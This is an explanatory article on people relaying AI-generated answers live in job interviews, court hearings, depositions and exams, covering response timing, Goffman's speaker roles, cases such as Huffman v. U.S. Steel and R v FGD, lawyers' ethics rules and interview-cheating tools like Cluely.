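# People who relay AI output in real time, and who is accountable for what they say

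## What it means to relay an AI's words live

Live relay means passing on an AI system's output during a conversation, exam or hearing, within the time allowed for a reply. The relayer is the person who speaks or writes the output, and the listener is the person or body that receives it, such as an interviewer, judge, examiner or customer. The practice became workable once language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could answer a question suitably within seconds.

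In an invented case, Marta is interviewing by video for a job as payroll manager at a hospital. The interviewer asks what she would do if she found that the hospital had underpaid its night staff for three months. Software on her laptop picks up the question, and a moment later an answer appears on her screen: "I would repay the full amount in the next pay run, and I would write to everyone affected before then." Marta reads it out as her own reply, and the interviewer writes it down. She had no view on the question before she read the answer, and she does not know whether a hospital payroll can make such a payment in one run.

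### From the question to the spoken answer

Several steps connect the question to Marta's reply. The call's audio feed captures the question, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. A language model uses that text, often with background such as a CV or a job description, to generate a reply. The reply appears on Marta's screen, though it could also appear on smart glasses or play as synthetic speech in an earpiece. She then says it aloud. In a typed exchange, the question arrives as text and she sends the reply as text, but the model generates it in the same way.

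United Nations University's *The New Arms Race*, a guide for employers, describes job candidates who repeat AI answers from a screen or an earpiece, and names smart glasses as another way to receive them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market figures that put shipments of glasses without displays, which can still deliver sound, 139% higher in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. It also cites a forecast that yearly shipments of see-through display glasses will roughly quadruple between 2026 and 2030.

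Each stage of producing a spoken AI reply takes time. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, gives rough figures for a system that answers aloud: 400 milliseconds to transcribe the speech, 800 to generate the reply and 400 to synthesise it, or 1.6 seconds if the stages run one after another. Overlapping them cuts the wait to about 0.9 seconds, because the synthesiser receives the first complete sentence while the model is still generating the next. A person relaying the reply can save time in the same way, by starting to speak the first sentence before the model has generated the last.

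Measured delays are longer. For *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues played recorded lines to three automated agents that negotiate freight rates, and timed how long the listener waited for a reply. The median wait was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. Part of that time was spent detecting that the caller had finished, and part sending audio across a network. Any call to an outside tool added about another second. The two software frameworks that reported their own delay understated the listener's wait by 9% and 22%.

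Those agents did their own talking, whereas a relayer who reads from a screen needs no synthetic speech but adds a human step. That step is quickest when she repeats what she hears. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016), a review of experiments in which one party supplies the words and another speaks them, reports that a practised person can run about a quarter of a second behind the source. Reading is slower. SocialMind, a research system that shows suggestions on smart glasses, limits each suggestion to 70 words. At the reading speed its designers assume, 200 words a minute, a full suggestion would take 21 seconds to read (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *SocialMind*). They also found that much of the delay in a simple system comes from waiting for the other person to stop talking. SocialMind therefore sends the unfinished sentence to the model every two seconds, so that a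 provisional suggestion appears on the lens early.

Relaying an AI's words live is hard to do at the pace of ordinary conversation. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) reviews the research and reports that the gap between speakers is typically under 300 milliseconds. People reply this quickly by planning what to say while the other person is still speaking. If they wait until their turn to start planning, even a simple sentence can take a second or more to prepare. An unusually long gap also conveys meaning, such as reluctance to grant a request.

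A short delay matters less when the question is difficult. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that whispers one to three words into the wearer's headset. A small model follows the transcript, and a larger model writes the prompt only when the small one predicts that the wearer needs help. Fifteen people read about an unfamiliar topic for a few minutes and then answered questions about it in conversation. Unaided, they got 37% right and took 3.3 seconds on average to start answering. With the whispered prompts, they got 87% right and took 4.9 seconds. Consulting GPT-4o on a web page gave nearly the same accuracy, but the delay rose to 13.4 seconds. The group was small and everyone did the unaided round first, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the gap between five seconds and thirteen is large, and it shows the benefit of capturing speech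 automatically instead of having someone stop to type the question.

Transcription errors also carry over into the AI's reply. In the freight test, the two systems that transcribed speech before generating a reply got about 5% to 6% of words wrong, but about 13% of spoken amounts. A reply based on a misheard figure reads as fluently as any other, so the relayer, who heard the real question, may be the only one who can notice the error.

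### A scale of assistance

Marta read her answer out unchanged. People also get much lighter help from AI, some of which the word "relay" doesn't describe well. The table shows five levels of help, using the same interview.

| Step | Example | What Marta still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation beforehand | She practises likely questions with a chatbot the night before | Everything she says on the day |
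| Looking up a fact | During the interview she checks the legal deadline for correcting wages | The argument and the wording |
| Prompts to select from | "Repay", "write to staff" and "audit" appear, and she builds an answer on two of them | The choice, the reasoning and the wording |
| Edited suggestions | A full answer appears; she drops the promise about the next pay run and rephrases the rest | A judgement on the content and some of the wording |
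| Verbatim relay | She reads the full answer unchanged | Her voice and manner |

Preparation doesn't count as live relay, because no output reaches the listener within the time for a reply. The other four steps do count, though looking up a fact only barely does. People have long looked up facts in a reference book on the desk.

Existing systems fall across the middle of the scale. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the whispered words are prompts that the wearer has to turn into sentences. The psychologist Stanley Milgram imagined something similar decades ago, with several human experts feeding suggestions to one speaker, who would choose among them. SocialMind is harder to place. It shows a few bullet points followed by a sample sentence, a format that 68% of the 60 people in its designers' survey preferred. The wearer may use either, and someone who works from the bullet points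 is selecting prompts, while someone who reads out the sample sentence is doing verbatim relay. The step therefore depends on how the person uses the tool on a given occasion and cannot be determined from a product description alone. Time pressure probably pushes people towards the bottom of the table, since a finished sentence is quicker to say than one that still needs composing.

### Why the time limit matters

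People also use AI to draft letters, essays and court filings, and there too the AI may help a little or write the whole thing. But unlike Marta, these writers have time before sending a draft to look up a claim, ask a colleague or throw the draft away.

Accounts of responsibility for AI-assisted writing depend on this interval. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, argue that a scholar who uses AI stays accountable because the scholar decides which generated text to include, edits it and stands behind the result. In live relay, the relayer has only a few seconds to do all of that, while also reading and keeping up her side of a conversation. Laboratory studies that Meyer reviews found that people plan their own speech more slowly and make more errors while hearing someone else speak. A relayer who tries to weigh a suggestion while the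 interviewer is still talking presumably faces the same interference, and if she stops to check, the silence may count against her.

Many writers neglect to check an AI's output even though they have the chance. Someone relaying it live may never have had that chance, though they could have chosen not to use the tool.

Live relay differs from drafting by degree, according to how much time a person has to check the AI's words. A customer typing into a chat window may wait a minute for an answer, and a written exam may allow two hours, so some checking is possible in both. The difference is sharpest in speech, where the speaker has only a second or two.

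### Animator, author and principal

Everyday language would call Marta the speaker and leave it there. The sociologist Erving Goffman thought the word "speaker" concealed several roles, and his division of it is the usual starting point for cases like hers. Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, distinguished three:

- The animator is the person whose voice produces the words. Goffman also called this role the "talking machine".
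- The author is whoever selected the sentiments and the words that express them.
- The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say".

Most of the time one person fills all three roles, so they go unnoticed. When someone quotes another person, the roles are split between them. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, analyses a recorded dinner-table story in which a woman named Ann tells how her husband, Don, asked their hosts whether they had chosen their wallpaper or been forced to accept it. Ann is the animator of the question because she speaks it. Don is its author because he composed it, and its principal because the others at the table hold him responsible for the insult. Nobody there is confused, because Ann announces that she is about to report what Don said.

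In the interview, Marta is the animator. The language model composed the words, so it fills the author's role at least to that extent, although Goffman wrote of the author as "someone". As far as the interviewer can tell, Marta is also the principal, because the sentence begins with "I" and states what she would do. She has said nothing to suggest that it came from anywhere else, so the interviewer hears her as filling all three roles.

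Relaying also leaves more to the AI than assisted writing does. O'Driscoll and McGreal rename Goffman's author the "designer" to separate shaping a text from owning its ideas. In their account, the human brings the ideas, and the human and AI work out the form together. In Marta's case, both the plan to repay everyone in one pay run and its wording came from the model.

Goffman's second distinction, between ways of delivering words, also bears on her case. A person may recite from memory, read aloud, or produce what he called fresh talk, which the speaker formulates moment to moment in response to the situation. He observed that answering a question requires fresh talk. A lecturer who turns from a script to audience questions changes mode, and the audience expects the change. Someone who relays an AI's answer verbatim is reading aloud when the listener expects fresh talk. The answer is persuasive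 because it was composed a moment ago for that question, though by the AI and not the person speaking.

Goffman would have warned against overstating the contrast. He wrote that fresh talk is never as fresh as it seems, and that people who speak off the cuff do not always use their own words or take the position those words express. Job candidates, for example, have long recited answers from books on interview technique. Goodwin objects that Goffman gave the speaker a rich internal structure but reduced hearers to simple points on a grid. This gap matters for live relay because whether Marta misled anyone depends on what the interviewer thought she was hearing.

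### Interpreters, teleprompters, scripts and human prompters

People spoke words they had not composed long before language models existed, mostly without scandal. Interpreters do this openly, and everyone can identify the principal, the person whose speech they are translating. Newsreaders with a teleprompter read a text that was finished before the broadcast, so it can't help them answer a guest's question. Gillespie and Corti point out that teleprompters and prepared speeches are one-way and cannot adapt to a live exchange.

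Call-centre scripts are a closer comparison. An agent may follow a script with branches for different customers, and Gillespie and Corti accept that a sufficiently elaborate one can sustain a real-time conversation. But somebody wrote each line of that script in advance, and the employer had the chance to read it before any customer heard it. Nobody had read Marta's answer before it appeared on her screen, and by then she was already due to speak.

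The closest comparison is covert prompting by another person. Milgram trained people to repeat, in face-to-face conversation, words secretly sent to them by someone elsewhere. He called the pair a cyranoid, after the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac woos a woman through a handsomer man. Gillespie and Corti replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. The two arrangements may look identical to the listener. But the hidden person in a cyranoid meant something by the words, can explain them afterwards and can share the blame, whereas Marta has no such person to point to.

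Marta's answer raises four questions. The first is whose statement it was, since she voiced it but a program composed it. The second is who is accountable if the hospital hires her because of a promise nobody could keep: Marta, the vendor that sold her the tool, or the developer whose model the tool runs on. If an employer had issued her the tool, as some do for sales calls, the employer would be another candidate. The third is what she should have disclosed, to whom and when. The fourth is whether her presence added any check. Designers and regulators often treat a system as safer when it has a human in the loop, meaning a person who stands between its output and its effect. Marta was in that position, but she had only a few seconds to decide and didn't know how a hospital payroll works.

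## Courts: witnesses, litigants and lawyers

People in court can lose a home, a company or their liberty because a judge or jury believed what someone said aloud. Courts therefore have rules about where a speaker's words may come from, and the rules differ for witnesses and advocates.

A witness tells the court what she remembers seeing, hearing or doing, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines her to test her account. Her evidence must be her own, "so far as practicable uninfluenced by what anyone else has said". English judges put this requirement most fully in *R v Momodou and Limani*, a 2005 Court of Appeal decision that Lady Justice May (2026) quoted at length in *R v FGD*. The law firm Dechert explains that others may therefore familiarise a witness with how a trial runs and whom she will meet there, but may not coach her by working with her on her answers.

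The judges in *Momodou* worried that a lying witness who rehearsed would soon learn how to improve the story, and that an honest one might shift the emphasis of her account without noticing, to fit a version that seemed more accurate or better remembered than her own. The rule against coaching witnesses covers both civil and criminal cases in England, and an Australian court applied it in 2013, according to Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026).

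An advocate is in court to exercise judgement. She need not have witnessed the events, and she may use an argument that a colleague drafted. But when a judge asks about the weak point in her case, she has to decide immediately what to concede and what to press, and a careless concession can lose her client the claim. Her duty of candour also requires her not to mislead the court and to correct any false statement she makes.

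Live relay undermines both a witness's answers and an advocate's. An AI system has no memory of the events, so an answer it generates is not evidence of what the witness remembers, even if the answer happens to be true. An advocate's relayed answer may be legally correct, but nobody has checked whether it is accurate or helps the client. Checking would fix that problem, but it would not turn a witness's relayed answer into evidence of what they remember.

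People who represent themselves do both jobs, sometimes within the same hour, and they make the hardest cases.

### Huffman v. U.S. Steel

A federal judge in Illinois has described in detail a lawyer relaying AI output. Darren Huffman had sued U.S. Steel, alleging that it failed to accommodate his disability and then retaliated against him for suing. His lawyer, Tom Applewhite, argued the case before Judge Nancy Rosenstengel in East St. Louis in November 2026. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes at length from her 30 November order.

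When he first paused, Applewhite asked for a moment and said he was "just writing notes" into a system that pulled up his record. The judge agreed because she wanted accurate answers. A few seconds later he resumed his argument, largely reading from a device. "Each time the Court posed a question," she wrote, he would stop and type on his phone before answering.

The judge asked the lawyer whether he was using AI, and he readily said yes. EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026) adds that he described an offline system drawing on a decade of case records. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using the AI.

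The judge's main finding was that the lawyer was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court", rather than just using the AI to search the record faster. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that he consulted the AI for nearly all her questions, and that she accused him of having "offloaded core legal tasks". She saw no sign that he considered whether an output was accurate or whether the argument served Huffman.

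Huffman lost. The judge said that the AI episode had not affected her ruling, and she chose not to sanction Applewhite. Instead, she changed her courtroom guidelines to say that neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant may use AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial", a rule she had thought "went without saying". Her order includes a footnote addressed to AI systems, as Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026) shows. Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly during the hearing.

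His defence has some merit. An offline system built on the case's own records is at least less likely to cite cases that do not exist, the best-known danger of legal chatbots. It also keeps the client's information off a stranger's servers. If he had used it to find a page number and then answered in his own words, he would only have been looking up a fact. But the judge described him relaying its output almost verbatim, and her complaint holds whether or not the answers were right. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, lawyers may use AI without saying so, but they are expected to check whatever it generates before they put it to a court. A lawyer who starts reading the text aloud a few seconds after it appears has hardly had time to do so.

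The judge's new rule is broader than her reasoning. She faulted Applewhite for depending on AI, which she distinguished from using it to search the record faster, but the rule bars both. There is a practical reason to bar both: a judge who sees a lawyer glance at a phone cannot tell whether it shows a page reference or a finished paragraph, so she would have to interrupt and ask each time. However, the rule also takes away a useful way for careful lawyers to find documents.

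Judges have more freedom. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli, of the federal court in central Florida, told a conference that he had used an AI tool mid-hearing to research a question that came up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because a judge sets the pace of the hearing, and so can read the result critically and ask both sides about it before relying on it.

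### Lawyers' duties, and AI tools for depositions

Rosenstengel wrote her rule for her courtroom, but American lawyers already had duties relevant to relaying AI output live. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, and nearly every state has adopted a version of them. Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgement, and Model Rule 3.3 forbids false statements to a court.

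In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing rules to generative AI but does not bind courts. A lawyer need not be an expert in the technology but must reasonably understand what a tool can do and where it fails. How much she must check its output depends on the tool and the task, and she may not delegate to it work that requires her own professional judgement. She also needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a system that learns from what users type. The committee was mainly concerned with research and drafting. The opinion always requires some checking, but it gives little help in deciding how much is enough when a lawyer must answer a judge immediately.

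Lawyers have argued most about these duties in connection with depositions, where a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial, usually with no judge present, and a transcript records the answers. LawNext's *This New AI Copilot Is Your Guardian Angel During a Deposition* (2024) describes one of the first live tools, Filevine's Depo CoPilot. It transcribes the questioning as it happens and alerts the lawyer to awkwardly worded questions, inconsistent testimony and points that need a follow-up. Verbit and a start-up called Deposely released similar products in early 2025.

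Jayne Reardon, a legal ethics specialist, objects that a lawyer who asks the questions a tool suggests may not be exercising independent judgement. Such lawyers are "just a mouthpiece for the AI tool", she told Law360 in *'Mouthpiece' Or Assistant?*, and a state bar might treat the tool as practising law without a licence. Mitchell Kossoris, co-founder of Deposely, replies that the software only makes suggestions, and that lawyers remain the decision makers as long as they have a "reasonable ability to make a decision" about what it produces. Verbit's chief legal officer, JP Son, points out that lawyers already use generative AI to strengthen their briefs.

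Son's comparison leaves out timing. A follow-up question is useful only while the witness is still on the subject. Kossoris names the right condition, but whether lawyers meet it depends on how they work. A lawyer questioning a witness can often read a suggestion while the witness answers the previous question, and she loses nothing by ignoring it. She can also pause before the next question without anyone minding much. An advocate facing a judge's question has neither advantage.

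A bad question also does less damage than a bad answer. It appears in the transcript, but a lawyer's questions are not evidence, opposing counsel can object to them, and the witness still gives their own answer. Reardon's objection is therefore weaker against a lawyer who picks among suggested follow-ups than against Applewhite, whose words were the argument itself. The objection is strong again if a lawyer reads out each suggestion as it appears, because the client is then paying for judgement that nobody has exercised.

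Some lawyers use general-purpose chatbots. Nicholas Myers told Law360 that he had used Anthropic's Claude in depositions since the beginning of 2025, mostly to corroborate testimony as he heard it. He does not use it for transcription because of possible ethical problems. Craig Brodsky, another ethics specialist, worries particularly about confidentiality, because a service might reuse what a lawyer enters, perhaps to the client's disadvantage. Verbit and Deposely say they do not train models on customers' data. Murray (2026), in *Real-Time AI Advocacy*, expects the legal system's response to determine how soon AI becomes an "embedded partner in advocacy".

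### Answers fed to a witness

In a deposition, the lawyer asking questions has some latitude to relay AI output, but the witness has almost none. The clearest example of the limit on witnesses involves a human voice rather than AI.

In *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), Judge Agnello had to decide who owned Oneta, a small property company in England. One claimant, Laimonas Jakstys, began giving evidence through a Lithuanian interpreter on 19 January 2026, and paused noticeably before his replies. After several questions, the opposing barrister, Sarah Walker, said she could hear interference coming from around him and asked whether he could take off his glasses. The interpreter, sitting beside him, could also hear the interference.

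The witness was wearing smart glasses, and the judge had him remove them. A few questions later, while the interpreter was translating, the phone in his inner jacket pocket began to broadcast the voice of someone on the line talking to him. The judge had the witness's solicitor take charge of the phone and the glasses. That evening the barristers switched on the glasses, which connected to the phone.

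Jakstys denied receiving answers. His call log showed a series of calls that day with a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last at 1.27, three minutes before he entered the witness box. He said that the contact was a taxi driver and that he thought ChatGPT had produced the voice. The judge believed neither explanation. She found that the last call had connected to his glasses and continued during his evidence, and that somebody was coaching him, but she did not decide who. Two days after he finished his first stint in the witness box, his barrister told the court that Jakstys had reported being robbed of his two phones and his passport. Jakstys produced no police report.

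*Oneta* is therefore a proven case of live coaching through smart glasses, but not of AI use. Blaming ChatGPT would not have saved the witness's evidence, because the *Momodou* rule protects a witness's own account from influence, whether the words come from a friend or a program.

The judge rejected his evidence "in its entirety", partly because of the glasses. She also found that other people had prepared his witness statements, that he had changed his story about how someone might have obtained his signature, and that he had signed English documents while insisting that he could not read English. His lack of credibility mattered more than it might have in another case, because few documents survived from the time and the two sides told opposite stories. The judge accepted the defendants' account that he had signed a disputed agreement, although a document examiner had reported very strong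 evidence that it was not genuine.

The claimants lost. According to Legal Futures' *High Court*, the judge also made an indemnity costs order against them. Such an order requires the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs on a more generous basis than usual, and the court gives the winner the benefit of any doubt about whether an expense was reasonable. Saara Idelbi, a barrister who commented on the case, expected the next coach to be an AI system. She noted that interference might not reveal a language model sending text to a lens.

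Ms Jones, who was suing Delta Air Lines for employment discrimination, had no lawyer at her deposition in Michigan. Delta's lawyer noticed that she seemed to be reading from her screen as she answered, and she admitted that she had ChatGPT open. When asked whether she was feeding it information during the questioning, she refused to say, claiming attorney-client privilege. Berman (2026), in *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred*, recounts that the parties had barely finished the preliminaries when the dispute arose. The judge, Susan DeClercq, held an emergency video conference that morning.

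Jones said she was using ChatGPT to learn how to proceed legally, and compared it to a lawyer sitting next to her who would know when to object. DeClercq ruled that Jones could not use ChatGPT, another AI platform, "any other person, any other anything" to help her answer questions. Jones also could not claim attorney-client privilege, because she had no lawyer.

DeClercq set this out in an order of 22 April 2026 that also dismissed the case for good. eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* (2026) makes clear that the case was dismissed because Jones had failed, over almost a year of extensions and warnings, to hand over documents, complete written answers and sign medical authorisations, not because she consulted a chatbot.

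Her explanation nonetheless exposes a gap in the ruling. A lawyer could have objected to an improper question but could not have told her what to answer. DeClercq's instruction put Jones in the same position as any other witness regarding help with answers, but it did not address how someone without a lawyer is supposed to know when to object.

Remote questioning makes such a ban hard to enforce. In *Templeton v. Osceola*, a Florida case from March 2026 that Berman also describes, the plaintiff wanted to give her deposition remotely, and the defendant objected that it could not monitor her use of AI if she did. The judge accepted that she had a good reason but found the defendant's argument more persuasive.

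In Formal Opinion 508, issued in August 2023, the ABA's ethics committee advised that lawyers may not signal answers to a witness during testimony, whether by a nudge under the table or, in a remote hearing, by text message. The committee was considering human helpers, but an earpiece carrying AI output would also feed answers to a witness, and do it faster, so a lawyer who set one up for a client would have no better excuse than one who texted the answers.

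Before the testimony starts, however, American lawyers may do much more to prepare a witness than English ones. Under Opinion 508, they may go through likely questions with her, rehearse her testimony and suggest wording, as long as they do not encourage her to say anything false. An English lawyer who did that would be coaching the witness. The difference matters for people who practise with a chatbot the night before they testify.

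### Rehearsing with a chatbot

In *R v FGD*, the Court of Appeal considered a complainant in a rape trial who had done this. The complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, defence counsel challenged them about where they had been at a particular time, and they went home and found screenshots showing where they had been. The trial judge then ordered a full download of their phone, which revealed two documents. These contained a summary of their account and 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers, under headings such as consent and physical evidence. An introduction, written in a warm, personal tone, included a request that the complainant make sure someone was with them and a promise to show how "strong and consistent" their account was.

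The complainant said they had put material into AI to help them prepare. The trial judge found that the complainant had been coached, whether by a person or a machine, and halted the prosecution because a fair trial was now impossible. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that it had.

On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed him and ordered a new trial. It accepted that this was coaching, which the prosecution had not disputed, but disagreed with him about the remedy. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently some years before using AI, and there were text messages from the time. Only their answers in cross-examination were open to suspicion. Jurors could read the AI documents, compare them with those answers and hear a firm warning from the judge. In *Momodou* itself, where a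 security company had arranged training for its staff before they testified, the trial judge had harshly criticised the training in front of the jury, and the convictions stood.

The court considered AI coaching easier to deal with than human coaching in one respect, because everything the AI had supplied was on record. Human coaching normally happens in private, and nobody can later establish exactly what the coach suggested. The advantage depends on the log surviving and on someone finding it, which in this case happened almost by accident. In *Oneta*, by contrast, the judge had a list of calls but no record of what the caller had said.

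The prosecution survived because there was both an earlier account and a complete record, and many witnesses will have neither. In *Godwin v Godwin*, a High Court case from April 2026, the defendant and his former wife said that ChatGPT had only tidied the grammar, spelling and presentation of their witness statements. They could not produce the original drafts, so the judge could not tell what it had changed and treated the evidence with caution, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. Proctor advises lawyers to keep the first draft for that reason. It also cites research by Samantha Chan and colleagues showing that conversational AI can amplify false memories in witness interviews, a harm to honest witnesses that the *Momodou* judges had feared.

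The *Momodou* rule also applies to rehearsal like the complainant's, even though it is not live relay. May wrote that courts do not permit coaching "by any means" and that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI. In an extreme case, a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. She also warned complainants in sexual cases that using AI may expose more of their online life to investigators and the defence. It is understandable that someone facing questions about a traumatic experience would turn to a chatbot, and a warning given only in court comes too late to help them.

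### People without a lawyer

DoNotPay, an American company that sold automated legal help by subscription, announced a courtroom test of its software in January 2023, before any of these cases. A defendant would contest a traffic ticket the following month while wearing an earpiece and repeating what the software generated. The company's founder, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan before the hearing. He said state bar officials had warned him he could go to jail.

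In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, alleged that DoNotPay had promoted its service as a robot lawyer without testing whether the output matched a human lawyer's work. The final order, in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming that the service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The order did not address whether a defendant should be allowed to use an accurately advertised service through an earpiece in court.

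The case for allowing it starts with the many people who would probably get no legal advice without AI. American law guarantees a lawyer to poor defendants facing serious criminal charges, but generally not to a tenant facing eviction or a worker suing an employer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

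Preparation can't fill the gap, because hearings are unpredictable. A judge may ask a tenant whether she is raising a defence she has never heard of, and her answer may decide whether she keeps her home. A lawyer would understand the question immediately, and a language model could explain it to her almost as quickly. That help is worth more if she has a disability that slows her reading or speech, or if English is her second language. The landlord's lawyer has years of training and, at a deposition, may also have an AI tool suggesting the next question.

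English courts have long let litigants bring a McKenzie friend, a lay supporter who may sit beside them, take notes and quietly advise them on how to run the case, but may not normally address the judge. If a neighbour with no legal training may help a tenant in this way, it is hard to see why a better-informed AI system may not.

Rosenstengel's reason for her rule doesn't fit the tenant either. Applewhite failed a client who relied on his professional judgement. A person representing herself has no client and never offered the court professional judgement. Yet the rule bars her along with the lawyers, and it hurts her more, because a lawyer who has to put away his phone still has his training.

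This argument is weaker when the tenant is testifying. She has no claim to help with her answers then, because all witnesses, rich or poor, must answer without it. DeClercq's ruling barred help from people as well as from ChatGPT. Equal treatment therefore supports the ban in the witness box.

The objections to a litigant using AI while she argues her own case are practical. A judge can see a McKenzie friend, question him and send him out if he causes trouble, but cannot see the advice a litigant is getting from her phone. The litigant who most needs that advice is also the least able to notice when it is wrong. If the program invents a precedent or concedes her best point, she will repeat the mistake in court, and she can't sue the program for professional negligence as she might sue a lawyer.

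A litigant who types to a chatbot during a hearing can't be sure whether her opponent will be able to obtain the exchange. Two American federal rulings in February 2026 reached different results, as Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* explains. A New York judge held that a fraud defendant could not keep his conversations with Claude secret, because the chatbot was not a lawyer and he had not used it at his lawyer's direction. A Michigan judge protected a self-represented worker's ChatGPT data under a separate doctrine that shields preparation for a lawsuit. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* identifies the Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, as the first in which a court had to decide whether such data is protected for someone without a lawyer.

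These risks justify conditions on live relay more than a ban. The tenant doesn't understand the question, so a judge could let her put it to a chatbot openly, give her a few minutes to read the reply, and then ask her to answer in her own words. That would slow the hearing, though less than an adjournment to look for a lawyer she can't afford. It would also remove most of the danger of live relay, because she would have time to think and everyone would know where the advice came from. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has at least seen that people without lawyers need separate treatment. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the council's working group on AI was moving towards recognising the "distinct and evolving challenges" that litigants in person pose.

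## Job interviews and exams: when the person is being measured

An examiner usually knows the answer to a question already and asks it to find out whether the candidate does, whereas a court questions a witness to learn what happened. From a few correct answers, the examiner infers that the candidate has an ability that will last into next year, when the questions are different and nobody is marking the answers. If the candidate is relaying AI output, the examiner can't infer this even when every answer is correct, because anyone with the same tool would have given the same answers.

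Relaying makes a good answer weaker evidence of ability, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half the applicants for Marta's job can run a payroll, and that they answer a certain question well 90% of the time, while the other applicants do so 30% of the time. A good answer then raises the chance that an applicant is capable from 50% to 75%. If every applicant relays an AI that answers well 95% of the time, a good answer leaves the chance at 50%, so the interviewer learns nothing from it. If the capable applicants answer for themselves and half of the others relay the AI, a good answer raises the chance only to 59%. An honest, capable applicant therefore gets less credit for the same answer than if nobody relayed, even if the interviewer never suspects anyone.

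Relaying AI output in an assessment can make the measurement invalid, be unfair to candidates who obeyed the rules, and deceive the examiner, who believes the words are the candidate's own. Each of these problems can occur without the others. An interviewer who invites every applicant to use AI, then treats their answers as proof of what they know unaided, has measured badly although nobody cheated. An applicant who knows the answer but reads out the AI's version because she is nervous deceives the interviewer, who still reaches the right conclusion about her. Giving everyone the tool would reduce the unfairness and announcing its use would end the deception, but the answers still wouldn't show what candidates know unaided.

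How much AI help distorts a test's result depends on what the test is meant to measure. In May 2026, staff in South Korea twice caught people using smart glasses during an English test that employers often use in hiring, according to Liu's *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (2026). In a language test, even an AI that only improves the wording replaces the ability being tested. The same help might do little harm in a payroll interview if the hospital cares only about the applicant's judgement, but most interviewers care about more than judgement. Matt Erhard, a recruiter, says he also listens for personality and communication style, which he can't assess unless candidates use their own words.

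### Interview Coder and Cluely

Software companies often test applicants with short programming puzzles like those on LeetCode, a practice website. Chungin "Roy" Lee and Neel Shanmugam, students at Columbia University, called such tests "useless" because they don't resemble a developer's work. They built Interview Coder, which supplies the answers during the interview. Lee posted a video showing how he had used it to win an internship offer from Amazon, which he later lost (Rumage, 2026, *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?*). Columbia suspended Lee at the end of March 2025, and both founders then dropped out.

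Three weeks later they had $5.3 million from investors and a broader product called Cluely. According to *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool* (Morris, 2025), the software read the user's screen, listened to the call and displayed answers in a window the other party could not see. It cost $20 a month. The company promised to help people "cheat on everything", including exams and sales calls. Its launch video showed a man using it on a date, though Lee later said dates were "not a real use case".

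Despite the slogan, Lee wrote that he did not consider this cheating. He expected such tools to become as common as the calculator and spellcheck. He argued that each time a technology makes people smarter, the world panics, adapts and then forgets it objected. The founders wrote in a manifesto that people had no reason to memorise facts, write code or do research when a model could do it much faster. They therefore told readers to "start cheating", arguing that it would no longer be cheating once everyone did it.

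In February 2026, Rumage still listed Cluely among the most popular apps for cheating in interviews. Cluely had several competitors by then, and Rumage listed Interview Coder among the apps designed for programmers. The makers of both products claimed that interviewers could not detect the software even when candidates shared their screens.

### How employers have responded

Cristina Flaschen, who founded the software company Pandium, told Rumage that she at first thought videos of people relaying answers in interviews were a social-media gimmick. Then she interviewed a man who struggled to discuss his own CV, including a company he had supposedly co-founded, and she noticed the AI's text reflected in his glasses. In a 2025 survey by the networking app Blind, 20% of American professionals admitted to secretly using AI in interviews.

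Some large employers, including Google, Cisco and McKinsey, are increasingly returning to in-person interviews, where candidates can't read answers from a hidden window on a laptop. This prevents cheating better than a promise not to cheat, but someone has to pay for the travel, and candidates who have young children or can't take a day off work may drop out.

Other employers rely on a rule against AI. Amazon and Google tell applicants not to use it and disqualify those they catch. Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, doesn't allow AI in its interviews either. This is consistent with selling one, because a company can expect its staff to use a tool all day and still want to know how much they understand without it.

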